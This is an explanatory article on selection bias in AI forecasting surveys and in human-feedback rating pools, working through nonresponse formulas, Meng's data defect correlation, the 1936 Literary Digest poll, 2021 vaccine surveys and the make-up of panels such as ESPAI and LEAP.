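# Who Is Missing from AI Forecasts and Human Feedback: Selection Bias and Its Corrections

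## What is a narrow pool, and what does it distort?

Selection bias is the error that arises when the people who supply data differ, in ways that affect the answer, from the people whose views the data should represent. In artificial intelligence (AI), it matters for two kinds of data. Forecasts about AI come from volunteers, such as researchers who fill in a questionnaire or traders on a prediction market. Human feedback, the ratings that companies use to train and rank AI models, comes from paid online workers and from users who choose to rate an answer.

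The *pool* is the people who supply the forecasts or ratings, and the *target population* is the people the result should represent. A pool is narrow when parts of the target population are missing or nearly missing from it. A large pool can still be narrow, as a million subscribers to one magazine would be if the target population were all citizens. A random sample of a hundred citizens would be small but have no built-in gaps.

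One of the best-known dates in AI forecasting comes from such a pool. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research project AI Impacts. From their answers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), calculated a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives 2047 as the median estimate of AI researchers, although about 85 percent of those contacted for the survey never answered.

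OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on contractors' judgements of its answers. Twenty-two percent of these contractors were Filipino and 22 percent were Bangladeshi (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, *Position*, 2024), though the two countries together have less than 4 percent of the world's population.

### Crowd forecasts

A crowd forecast starts from individual probabilities. Each ESPAI respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, for example a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2090. Two steps lead from such answers to one curve, as Adamczewski explained in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The analyst fits a smooth probability distribution to each person's answers and then combines the distributions. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions, a family of curves that suits waiting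 times, and took the mean. For every year t they averaged the probabilities of the 1,714 people who had answered the HLMI question:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The averaged curve F(t) reaches 0.5 in 2047. That year is the "median date," which may not be the date the middle respondent would name.

Other projects use the median, the answer with half the crowd above it and half below. This choice affects how much the result changes when one person is missing. If three people put the chance of an event at 5, 10 and 60 percent, the mean is 25 percent and the median is 10 percent. Without the person at 60, both are 7.5 percent.

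Prediction markets combine opinions through trading. A contract pays one dollar if an event happens, and people buy it when they think the price is too low and sell it when they think the price is too high. A price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 30 percent. Traders who stake more money move the price further, so their opinions get more weight in the forecast.

### Training on human feedback

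To collect feedback, developers show a rater a prompt with two or more answers from a model and ask which is better. The records of these choices are preference data. Since raters cannot judge every answer that a model will ever produce, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r. A standard formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

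P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices. The developers then use the language model to generate answers to many new prompts and score those answers with the reward model. They adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The formula has no term for who the rater was. Suppose 70 percent of a pool prefers a blunt answer to a polite one. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85 in favour of the blunt answer, and training pushes the model towards bluntness for every user. If only 40 percent preferred the blunt answer, the gap would be about −0.41 and training would push the model towards politeness.

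### Where people go missing

People can go missing at several points between the target population and the final dataset. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives figures for most of these points in the 2023 ESPAI. Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote the *FAQ* to defend the survey's methods.

Some people are excluded before any invitations go out, because organisers can reach only those on some list or channel, called the sampling frame. For the ESPAI survey, Grace's team used researchers who had published at six venues and found contact details for around 20,000 of them. An engineer who builds AI systems at a company but publishes nothing is not on that list, even if willing to answer. More people can be lost at the invitation stage. Grace's team wrote to everyone it could reach, but many projects invite only a selection, and some emails end up in spam folders.

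Unit nonresponse, where an invited person does not take part at all, was by far the largest loss the team could count. The team offered $50, sent many reminders and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Even so, only 15 percent of those contacted answered any questions. About 15 percent of the people who looked at questions left without answering one.

Few participants dropped out once they had started the survey. Of the 2,778 who took part, 2,650 (95 percent) finished, a higher share than in 2022, when 536 of 738 did. The rate at which people skipped a question they were shown, called item nonresponse, averaged 4 percent. It was highest, at 10 percent, for a question about how soon machines could take over the job of AI researcher. Many questions still have far fewer answers than participants, because the questionnaire was long and the organisers randomly assigned each person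 only some of it. For example, only 774 people answered the question on automating all occupations. Because the assignment was random, the smaller sample makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it.

The share of people missing from a survey limits how far their absence can shift the median. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI. AI Impacts considered the worst case, in which everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was among the least worried. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is also 5 percent. This kind of calculation can't rule out a large bias from the 85 percent who never began the survey. They outnumber the participants by more than five to one, so without some evidence about their views, the median of all invited researchers could lie anywhere.

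Rating work loses people at the same points. The sampling frame is the membership of platforms such as Prolific, Upwork or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A task may be open only to members who have passed a quiz, and many of those members will not take it. Raters who accept can often continue for as long as they like, so those who persist supply more of the data. The form often has no "don't know" button, so raters without an opinion have to produce one. This may matter little. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment that offered the button to half the raters. Fewer than 3 percent of those raters used it, and offering it had no effect on the overall distribution of labels.

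These losses distort a result only if people's answers are linked to their response propensity, the probability that they take part. Eckman and colleagues imagine a keen cyclist who resents cars in bike lanes. This cyclist is more likely to accept a job labelling photos of possible parking violations, and also more likely to see a violation in an unclear photo, so a pool full of such cyclists will report too many. A pool full of left-handed people would be just as unbalanced but would probably label the photos well. Statisticians have exact formulas for the size of the error, which depends on how strong the link is and how unevenly people take part.

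### Misleading answers from the right people

Measurement error is a separate problem that occurs when the right person takes part but gives an answer that misstates what they think. A respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and fit it to the options, and any of these steps can fail. Some people take shortcuts, such as choosing the first acceptable option.

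The ESPAI forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. The organisers asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. They asked the other half how likely HLMI would be after a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The 50 percent point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who named probabilities. The organisers had split the respondents at random, so selection cannot explain the difference.

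A still wider gap separates 2047 from 2116, the year by which respondents saw a 50 percent chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much, when doing all tasks and doing all jobs sound like nearly the same achievement. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the question about all occupations followed several about particular jobs. Even with a perfectly representative pool of researchers, readers would still have to choose between dates almost seventy years apart.

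The design of a labelling task also affects the ratings. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, describes an experiment with five designs of one task. The share of offensive-language labels ranged from 52 to 59 percent, depending on the design. Recruiting new annotators would not have fixed this problem, and better wording does not make up for the absence of people who were never asked.

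### Accuracy and representation

Anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's age, employer and country do not affect the calculation. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who gave it an 80 percent chance scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30 percent scores 0.49.

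A pool's forecasts can therefore be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the pool is representative. METR rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast what the record would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3 hours for the public and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

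Todd (2026), a panellist and so a pool of one, had predicted about six hours and judged in October that this was on track, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. But Todd calls another estimate "woefully off". It gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar award, by December 2027. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The far broader pool in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the 2024 round of ESPAI, did no better, with a median of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of that kind.

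Preference data have no such check. If 60 percent of raters prefer the shorter of two answers, no later event can prove them wrong. The data can be wrong only by misrepresenting the population they are meant to describe, and nobody can judge that until someone specifies the population.

Forecasts and ratings overlap. Some rating tasks have right answers, such as whether a photo shows a bicycle, and a forecast can also serve as an opinion poll. AI Impacts surveys researchers partly to test the assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That test works even if the forecasts are inaccurate, as long as the pool resembles AI researchers as a whole.

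One LEAP question uses the panel both to forecast and to decide the outcome. Panellists forecast whether more than half of LEAP panellists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means roughly an AI system that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work for a comparable cost. The median expert gave such agreement an 80 percent chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. That amounts to roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the date is not directly comparable with ESPAI's 2047. The outcome will also depend on who is on the panel at the time.

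### Choosing the target population

Several target populations are defensible for a chatbot. A company might want the data to represent its users, and a government might want them to represent its citizens. A broader choice is everyone the answers affect, including people who never use the product. Eckman and colleagues raised the choice between users and affected people in a footnote and left it for later work. The choice depends partly on facts, such as who uses a model and who suffers from its mistakes. But how much an affected outsider should count relative to a regular user is partly a value judgement, which can't be settled by choosing a better sampling method.

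Eckman and colleagues' 2026 course gives the example of anti-gay tweets, which a straight majority may rate as safe although they harm LGBTQ+ people. The verdict depends on which group's ratings are the target. Suppose 1,000 raters mirror a country's adults, and 900 of them are straight. If 180 of the straight raters (20 percent) and 90 of the other 100 find a tweet harmful, then 27 percent of all raters find it harmful, compared with 90 percent of those who aren't straight.

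The tweet's label depends on the target population. Only 27 percent of all adults find the tweet harmful, so a majority rule labels it safe. Among the group that the tweet attacks, 90 percent find it harmful, and the same rule labels it harmful. Every rater understood the question and nobody dropped out. The pool represents adults accurately, but nine-tenths of its raters are outside the group under attack. Adding ten thousand raters in the same proportions would not change either result.

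## How does uneven participation turn into error?

Suppose the organisers of a survey invite 1,000 people and 150 answer. The organisers want the mean answer of all 1,000, which combines those who answered and those who didn't in proportion to their numbers. With m as the nonresponse rate, here 0.85:

mean of everyone = (1 − m) × mean of respondents + m × mean of nonrespondents

Subtracting this from the respondents' mean gives the bias:

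bias = m × (mean of respondents − mean of nonrespondents)

Suppose 85 percent of the people invited to take a survey do not reply. If 60 percent of the respondents say yes and 50 percent of the others would have, the survey reports 60 percent when the true figure is 51.5. The bias is the nonresponse rate times the difference between the two groups, which is 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points. Organisers know the nonresponse rate exactly, but they rarely know the difference between the groups because they don't have the nonrespondents' answers.

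This formula sorts people into two fixed groups, yet someone who ignores an email on a busy Monday might have answered it on Thursday. A second version gives each person a response propensity p. Over many repetitions of the survey, people count in the respondents' mean in proportion to their propensities, which leads to

bias ≈ Cov(p, y) / p̄

where y is the answer and p̄ is the mean propensity. The covariance, Cov(p, y), is the average of p × y minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if people with high answers are more likely to take part, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if propensity and answer are unrelated.

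### What a response rate shows

The table applies the covariance formula to a population that is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, so the correct result is always 50 percent.

| Response rate of "yes" people | Response rate of "no" people | Overall response rate | Reported "yes" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 50% | none |
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 67% | 17 points |
| 40% | 10% | 25% | 80% | 30 points |
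| 80% | 40% | 60% | 67% | 17 points |

The first two surveys have the same low response rate, but only the second is biased. The third row shows the second survey after the organisers sent reminders that worked only on the "yes" people, which raised the response rate and nearly doubled the bias. The last survey has four times the response rate of the second but exactly the same bias, because "yes" people are still twice as likely to reply.

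A high response rate limits how far a survey's result can be from the truth. If half the population would answer "yes" and 60 percent of the population responds, the "yes" share among respondents can be at most 83 percent, which happens when every "yes" person replies. With a 15 percent response rate, it could reach 100 percent.

Response rates predict bias weakly in real surveys too. Groves and Peytcheva found this in a 2008 meta-analysis of 59 studies that had some way to learn about nonrespondents, such as administrative records. Much of the variation in bias was between different estimates from the same study, so a single survey can be badly off on one question and nearly right on another.

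*Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias* (Brick and Tourangeau, 2017) reanalyzed the same data and also found important differences between studies, so some surveys have more bias than others across their estimates generally. It showed that, in theory, raising response rates can reduce the average bias of a study's estimates. ESPAI's low response rate is not in itself evidence of bias.

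### Meng's identity

Nobody observes propensities directly. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked instead with a record of who actually took part. Let R be 1 for each participant and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the fraction of the population that took part. With R in place of p, the covariance formula is exact for the sample at hand: the error is Cov(R, y) / f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves

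error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person takes part and what they answer. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The middle term depends on how much of the population is missing. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and a single participant would be enough. The identity follows from algebra and assumes only that people's recorded answers are true.

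If 3,000 people respond from a population of 20,000, roughly the scale of the 2023 ESPAI, the response rate f is 0.15 and the middle term is √(0.85/0.15), or 2.38. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, σ is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.05, invented for this example, the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.5 = 0.06, so the survey result would be 56 percent "yes" instead of 50.

In this example, a correlation of 0.05 means that 16.8 percent of the "yes" people and 13.2 percent of the "no" people responded, a difference that an organiser would probably not notice.

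The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate. Setting the squared error equal to that of a random sample gives approximately

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

In the example, this is 0.176 / 0.0025, or about 71, so the 3,000 answers are about as accurate as 71 random ones. But an analyst who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error of less than 2 points, giving a range of roughly 54 to 58 percent, which excludes the true value. More answers would narrow the range around the wrong value, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

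Recruiting more people in the same way reduces the error only slowly. Doubling the participants to 6,000 without changing the correlation reduces the error from 6 points to 3.8, while halving the correlation reduces the error to 3 points with no extra participants. Similarly, adding more forecasters who share a blind spot doesn't cancel the error they have in common.

Random sampling works because selection by lottery doesn't depend on people's answers. Any correlation between being selected and giving a particular answer is then due to chance, and is typically about 1/√N for a population of N people. For 20,000 people that is 0.007, so a correlation of 0.05 makes the error about seven times as large as that of a random sample of the same size. In a country of hundreds of millions, the same correlation makes the error far larger by this comparison. Meng calculates that if half of all eligible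 US voters, about 115 million people, answered with a correlation of 0.05, their answers would give an estimate no more accurate than one from 400 randomly selected people.

Researchers can measure the correlation after an election. Using a large survey of the 2016 US presidential race, Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to be recorded in the data as Trump voters. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

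If the correlation is similar everywhere, errors measured in random-sampling standard deviations should be larger in states with bigger electorates. Meng found this pattern in polling on the 2016 election, and *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) describes a similar one in a poll on the 2024 race. The error for Trump exceeded ten standard deviations in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the expected range in Vermont and Wyoming. Errors for Kamala Harris were smaller and less common.

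Analysts can't tell from the sample alone how taking part correlates with the answers people give, because everyone in the sample took part. They need an outside benchmark, such as an election result for a poll. For a forecasting survey, the outcome of the event isn't such a benchmark, because it doesn't show what the people who ignored the invitation would have predicted.

### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

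The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, had used postal polls to predict the winner of every presidential election since 1916. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. Of those, 54 percent were for the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, and 41 percent were for President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won the election with 61 percent of the vote.

The Literary Digest poll's earlier successes had concealed a Republican lean. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, compared the magazine's state figures with the official results. The polls overstated the Republican share by an average of 4.9 points in 1924 and 7.3 in 1928. The Republican won both years, so the lean exaggerated the victory without changing the predicted winner. The average error was only 0.3 points in 1932, but rose to 17.4 in 1936.

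George Gallup, who had recently founded a rival polling organisation, blamed the sampling frame. The *Digest* had taken most of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, and in the Depression the people on those lists were richer than other voters. Textbooks repeated this account for decades. In 1976 the statistician Maurice Bryson called the account a myth and blamed voluntary response instead, but he offered no data.

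Don Cahalan, then a student, persuaded Gallup's organisation to ask people in May 1937 how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it in. Peverill Squire analysed the answers in 1988 and concluded that the *Digest* would have picked the right winner if everyone who received a ballot had returned it. Squire still attributed more of the error to the mailing list (11 points) than to nonresponse (7 points), but called the calculation rough.

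Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, reversed that ranking. In Gallup's sample, 64 percent of ballot recipients said they had returned the ballot, but the true rate was 24 percent. Lusinchi corrected for this overreporting and for the known result of the *Digest* poll. Of the votes for the two main candidates, Roosevelt had 42.9 percent among people who returned the ballot and an estimated 60.9 percent among those who did not. The nonresponse rate was 76.2 percent, so the formula at the start of this section gives 0.762 × 18 = 13.7 points of nonresponse bias. Roosevelt's share on the whole mailing list would have been 56.6 percent, 5.9 points below the actual 62.5, and the list accounts for that remaining error.

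The split is less certain than the decimals suggest. Gallup's interviewers filled quotas instead of drawing people at random, and respondents had to remember what they had done with a postcard six months earlier. They also overreported voting for Roosevelt. Lusinchi had no independent figure for nonrespondents, so he applied the correction that fitted the respondents. Nonresponse was the larger part with or without that correction, but without it, Roosevelt's share among nonrespondents would be 66.1 percent and nonresponse would account for almost 18 of the 19.6 points.

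Landon's supporters returned their ballots more often than Roosevelt's whether or not they had a car or a telephone, so wealth does not explain who replied, although in some of these groups the difference could have been due to chance. Among professionals, 43 percent of Landon's supporters replied, compared with 16 percent of Roosevelt's. Lusinchi attributes the difference to people who were angry about Roosevelt's New Deal and used the poll to say so.

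The *Digest*'s error of 19.6 points is what one would expect from a random sample of about six voters. A better address list, the remedy Gallup's explanation suggests, would have removed only part of that error. With a perfect list and the same pattern of replies, the *Digest* would still have been wrong by about 14 points.

### Vaccine surveys in 2021

Two of the largest surveys of the COVID-19 pandemic went wrong in much the same way. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of first vaccine doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). All three surveys aimed to represent US adults.

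| Survey | Responses | How it reached people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Invitation at the top of the Facebook feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | Text or email to a random sample of households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | Panel recruited by post from a national address list | 4.2 points |

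Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook sample had an effective size below 10 in April. The smallest survey also had the most reliable 95 percent intervals, which contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph, and the true figure was far outside them.

The Household Pulse and Facebook surveys both began with random samples but lost that advantage when few people replied. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (Andridge, 2023) reports response rates of 6.6 to 7.8 percent for the Household Pulse. On a typical day, only 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the Facebook users who saw the invitation answered. About half of the Axios-Ipsos panellists responded, and Ipsos had given tablets and internet access to panellists without internet at home.

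Demographics explain part of the Facebook survey's error. People with no education beyond high school were 39 percent of adults but only 21 percent of the weighted sample, and they were less likely to have been vaccinated. But the Household Pulse survey, which was weighted to match the population on education, race, age and sex, still overstated uptake by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only the Facebook survey's age and gender categories. The wave's overestimate rose to 2 points, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the difference between the two surveys came from who was in each sample before weighting.

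The errors also grew between January and May. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen without any change in who responds. Early in the year, age and occupation largely determined who could get a dose. Once everyone was eligible, vaccination depended on people's own choices, which were more closely tied to whether they answered surveys. A pool that is adequate for a question can therefore become misleading on it within a few months.

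Some of the error may not come from selection. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that the data defect correlation cannot separate sampling bias from other survey errors. If unvaccinated people say they have had a dose, the calculation counts this as selection. Bradley and colleagues accept that their figure covers errors of every kind, including those from question wording, which did differ between the surveys. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered the answer "Yes, I have", while the other two asked people about themselves. This difference weakens the comparison with Axios-Ipsos but doesn't change how inaccurate the big surveys were.

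The reply also defends big surveys as a way to track trends, arguing that the correlation doesn't test whether a survey suits that purpose. A constant bias would cancel out when an analyst compares two dates. But the bias in both big surveys grew, so they overstated the speed of vaccination as well as its level.

Surveys elsewhere also overestimated vaccine uptake. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared the Facebook survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses, to a designed survey of about 2,700. The Facebook survey had an average error of 37 points, and the designed survey 14. For Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 surveys, with a median error of 9.8 points. Twenty-nine missed the official rate by more than chance would explain, and 24 of those were too high. The eight surveys that began before July 2021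 had a median error of 2.6 points and mostly underestimated uptake, which again suggests that the link between vaccination and participation changed over time.

Smaller surveys are not necessarily more accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure.

### Ignorable and nonignorable selection

Corrections rely on what organisers know about people, such as their age, region or education. Selection is ignorable if, among people who share these traits, taking part is unrelated to the answer they would give, and nonignorable otherwise.

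Imagine 1,000 adults, half of them graduates. Eighty percent of the graduates and 40 percent of the others are vaccinated, so the true rate is 60 percent. Suppose 20 percent of graduates and 10 percent of the others respond to a survey, whether or not they are vaccinated. The respondents are then 100 graduates and 50 others, and 67 percent of them are vaccinated. Counting each non-graduate twice restores the balance between the groups and brings the estimate to 60 percent.

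Suppose instead that 20 percent of vaccinated people and 10 percent of unvaccinated people respond, whatever their education. The survey estimate is then 75 percent vaccinated. Weighting the two educational groups back to equal size lowers this only to 73 percent, because vaccinated people are overrepresented within each group. The weighted sample matches the population on education, but its estimate is still 13 points too high. An analyst who sees only the respondents' answers and education cannot tell which kind of selection produced the sample.

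The *Digest* poll resembles the second case, since Landon's supporters were more willing to reply within almost every occupation. Weighting by occupation would have left most of that bias in place. Weighting by past vote might have worked better, because past vote is more closely related to the answer. The *Digest* had asked people how they voted in 1932, and about 51 percent of respondents said they had voted Republican, compared with 40 percent of actual voters, according to a Runestone Academy statistics textbook. Selection that is nonignorable when organisers know only people's occupation can become much closer to ignorable when they also know how people voted last time.

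Political partisanship might have been such a trait in the vaccine surveys, but neither of the two big ones recorded it, and the law bars US census agencies from asking about it. Andridge suggests that people opposed to vaccines were less willing to fill in a questionnaire about the pandemic, and that some may have distrusted a government survey in particular.

Even without data on the missing trait, analysts can calculate how wrong the result would be under different assumptions. Andridge used demographic traits to predict vaccination, then measured how far the respondents' predicted values differed from those of the whole population. Andridge converted that difference into an estimate for the people who had not responded, using a number φ between 0 and 1. When φ is 0, participation depends only on measured traits and selection is ignorable, while a value of 1 means that participation depends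 on vaccination itself. The data contain no information about φ, so Andridge tried the whole range.

Suppose nonrespondents score 0.1 standard deviations below respondents on the demographic prediction, and the prediction has a correlation of 0.5 with vaccination. Nonrespondents are then lower on the model's underlying scale of vaccination by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations if φ is 0, and by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 if φ is 1. These bounds are tighter when demographics predict the answer better. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the shift could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5 standard deviations. Applied to the two big surveys, the method would have detected that their estimates were too high and put useful bounds on the error, without using the CDC figures.

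## Who makes forecasts about AI, and how do the groups differ?

Researchers need some record of who took part in order to weight a pool or, as Andridge did, put bounds on its bias. For AI forecasts, the organisers of invited panels often publish figures on their members, but there is very little information about the people who use open forecasting sites and prediction markets.

### Tournaments, platforms and markets

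Most superforecasters earned the title in a tournament about geopolitics. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, ran a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes it as a series of competitions in which participants forecast the same events and organisers judged them by criteria set in advance. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing research teams, recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth, and required a bachelor's degree. Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who ran the project, reported in 2014 that 83 percent of participants were men, 74 percent were US citizens, and the average age was about 40.

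*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who either finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of the ACE forecasting tournament or did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The company Good Judgment Inc. keeps the list of superforecasters. They are chosen for accuracy, but only people who had heard of these contests and volunteered could qualify.

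Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts on many subjects, lets anyone register and choose which questions to answer. There seems to be no published breakdown of its forecasters by gender, education, country or age, so descriptions of them, including the two comments cited here, rest on impressions rather than data. Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a December 2025 forum post, says Metaculus is heavily used by readers of the web forum LessWrong and by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Bouchard says many in both communities expect AGI soon. A commenter on *Forecasting could use more gender diversity*, a post by a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, thinks Metaculus users share the biases of other "extremely online" communities,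 and suspects this is partly because most users are men.

The people who bet on AI questions in prediction markets are just as poorly documented. Even a headcount of traders would not show whose money moves the price, since women, for example, could be 30 percent of a market's traders but supply 5 percent of the money.

The makeup of an expert panel depends first on what its organisers count as expertise. ESPAI's criterion was a publication at one of six AI venues. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, sought foreign policy experts, and 350 responded. They split almost evenly on whether only a few actors will be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, gives no breakdown of these experts by gender, age or country.

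### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP is much better documented. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results in November 2025, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public had taken part. The institute surveys them roughly once a month and plans to continue for three years.

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it looked for prominent people in four fields. The table shows how many people it listed in each field and how many of them completed a survey.

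| Field | Main ways of finding people | People listed | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Most-cited AI authors; authors of top-rated papers at two conferences | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | Most-cited authors on AI and technology; a standing panel of US economists; speakers and guests at AI events | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | Contributors to leading AI models; technical staff at heavily funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
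| Policy | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These rows account for 280 of the 339 experts. Many of the others probably came through recommendations, which brought in 172 more invitees. The institute asked people to name two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which makes it harder for one circle of friends to fill the panel. Twelve panellists had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI.

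The institute hoped to include 550 employees of well-funded AI companies in its first round but could identify only 370, because the database it used had no contacts for some of the companies. The industry staff it listed were also the least likely group to take part. After the institute reassigned panellists to their current field, 119 of the 339 worked in policy and 76 in industry.

Murphy and colleagues compared the first-wave respondents with the people on the original list.

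| | Original list | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Have a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Tied to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

The last two rows show that people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as people without them, and people at top labs were about 0.4 times as likely as everyone else. The institute defined ties broadly, to include anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had received money from effective altruist funders, so the label describes a professional network as much as a set of beliefs.

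The weights bring the panel close to the original list, which was itself 77 percent male and 60 percent North American. Only 3 percent of the people on the list lived outside Asia, Europe and North America. This isn't a problem if the target population is the experts whom policymakers consult, but it would matter for estimating what AI specialists around the world expect. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting barely changed the forecasts.

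The superforecasters were far easier to recruit. The institute invited 67 through Good Judgment Inc., and 60 are on the panel. They also stayed in the study. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) still reports 58 superforecasters, along with 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public. The institute did not weight the superforecasters' answers.

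Members of the public came from CloudResearch Connect, a platform where people do online studies for pay. The institute invited about 2,600 people, mostly ones who had worked hard on its earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks. Few older Republicans and people without a college degree joined, so the institute recruited more of both. It then weighted the group to match US adults on age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income, education and party. It used a method called raking, which adjusts the weights to match one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until the group matches on all of them.

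Raking matches a sample to the population on each trait separately, but not on combinations of traits. A sample can have the right share of Republicans and the right share of people over 50 and still have too few Republicans over 50, which is a good reason to recruit them directly. Weighting also can't correct for willingness to spend half an hour on forecasting questions for $8, because everyone in the group was willing. The experts received about $167 per survey and the superforecasters about $83.

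### Why are there so few women?

Men were 83 percent of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers and 78 percent of LEAP's first expert respondents. When the Forecasting Research Institute advertised for research analysts, about 80 percent of the applicants were men, according to *Forecasting could use more gender diversity*. Its author found this puzzling, because forecasting draws on international relations, history and behavioural science, and none of these fields lacks women.

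Readers of the post suggested two main explanations. The first is confidence, because it takes some nerve, or arrogance, to assume that one can answer a question about the expansion of NATO. A related idea is that women are less likely than men to apply for a job unless they meet every requirement. The second is social networks. People in a small field hear about openings from friends, and if most of the field is male, most of those friends will be too. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses by people who know the field, and nobody in the discussion tested them.

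LEAP's figures allow a partial test of whether women are more reluctant than men to forecast. The list of people invited was 77 percent male, and the group that accepted was 78 percent male. If women had been half as likely as men to accept, the group would have been 87 percent male. The shortage of women was therefore already present in the list, which the institute had built from citation counts, the credits on AI models and the staff pages of think tanks.

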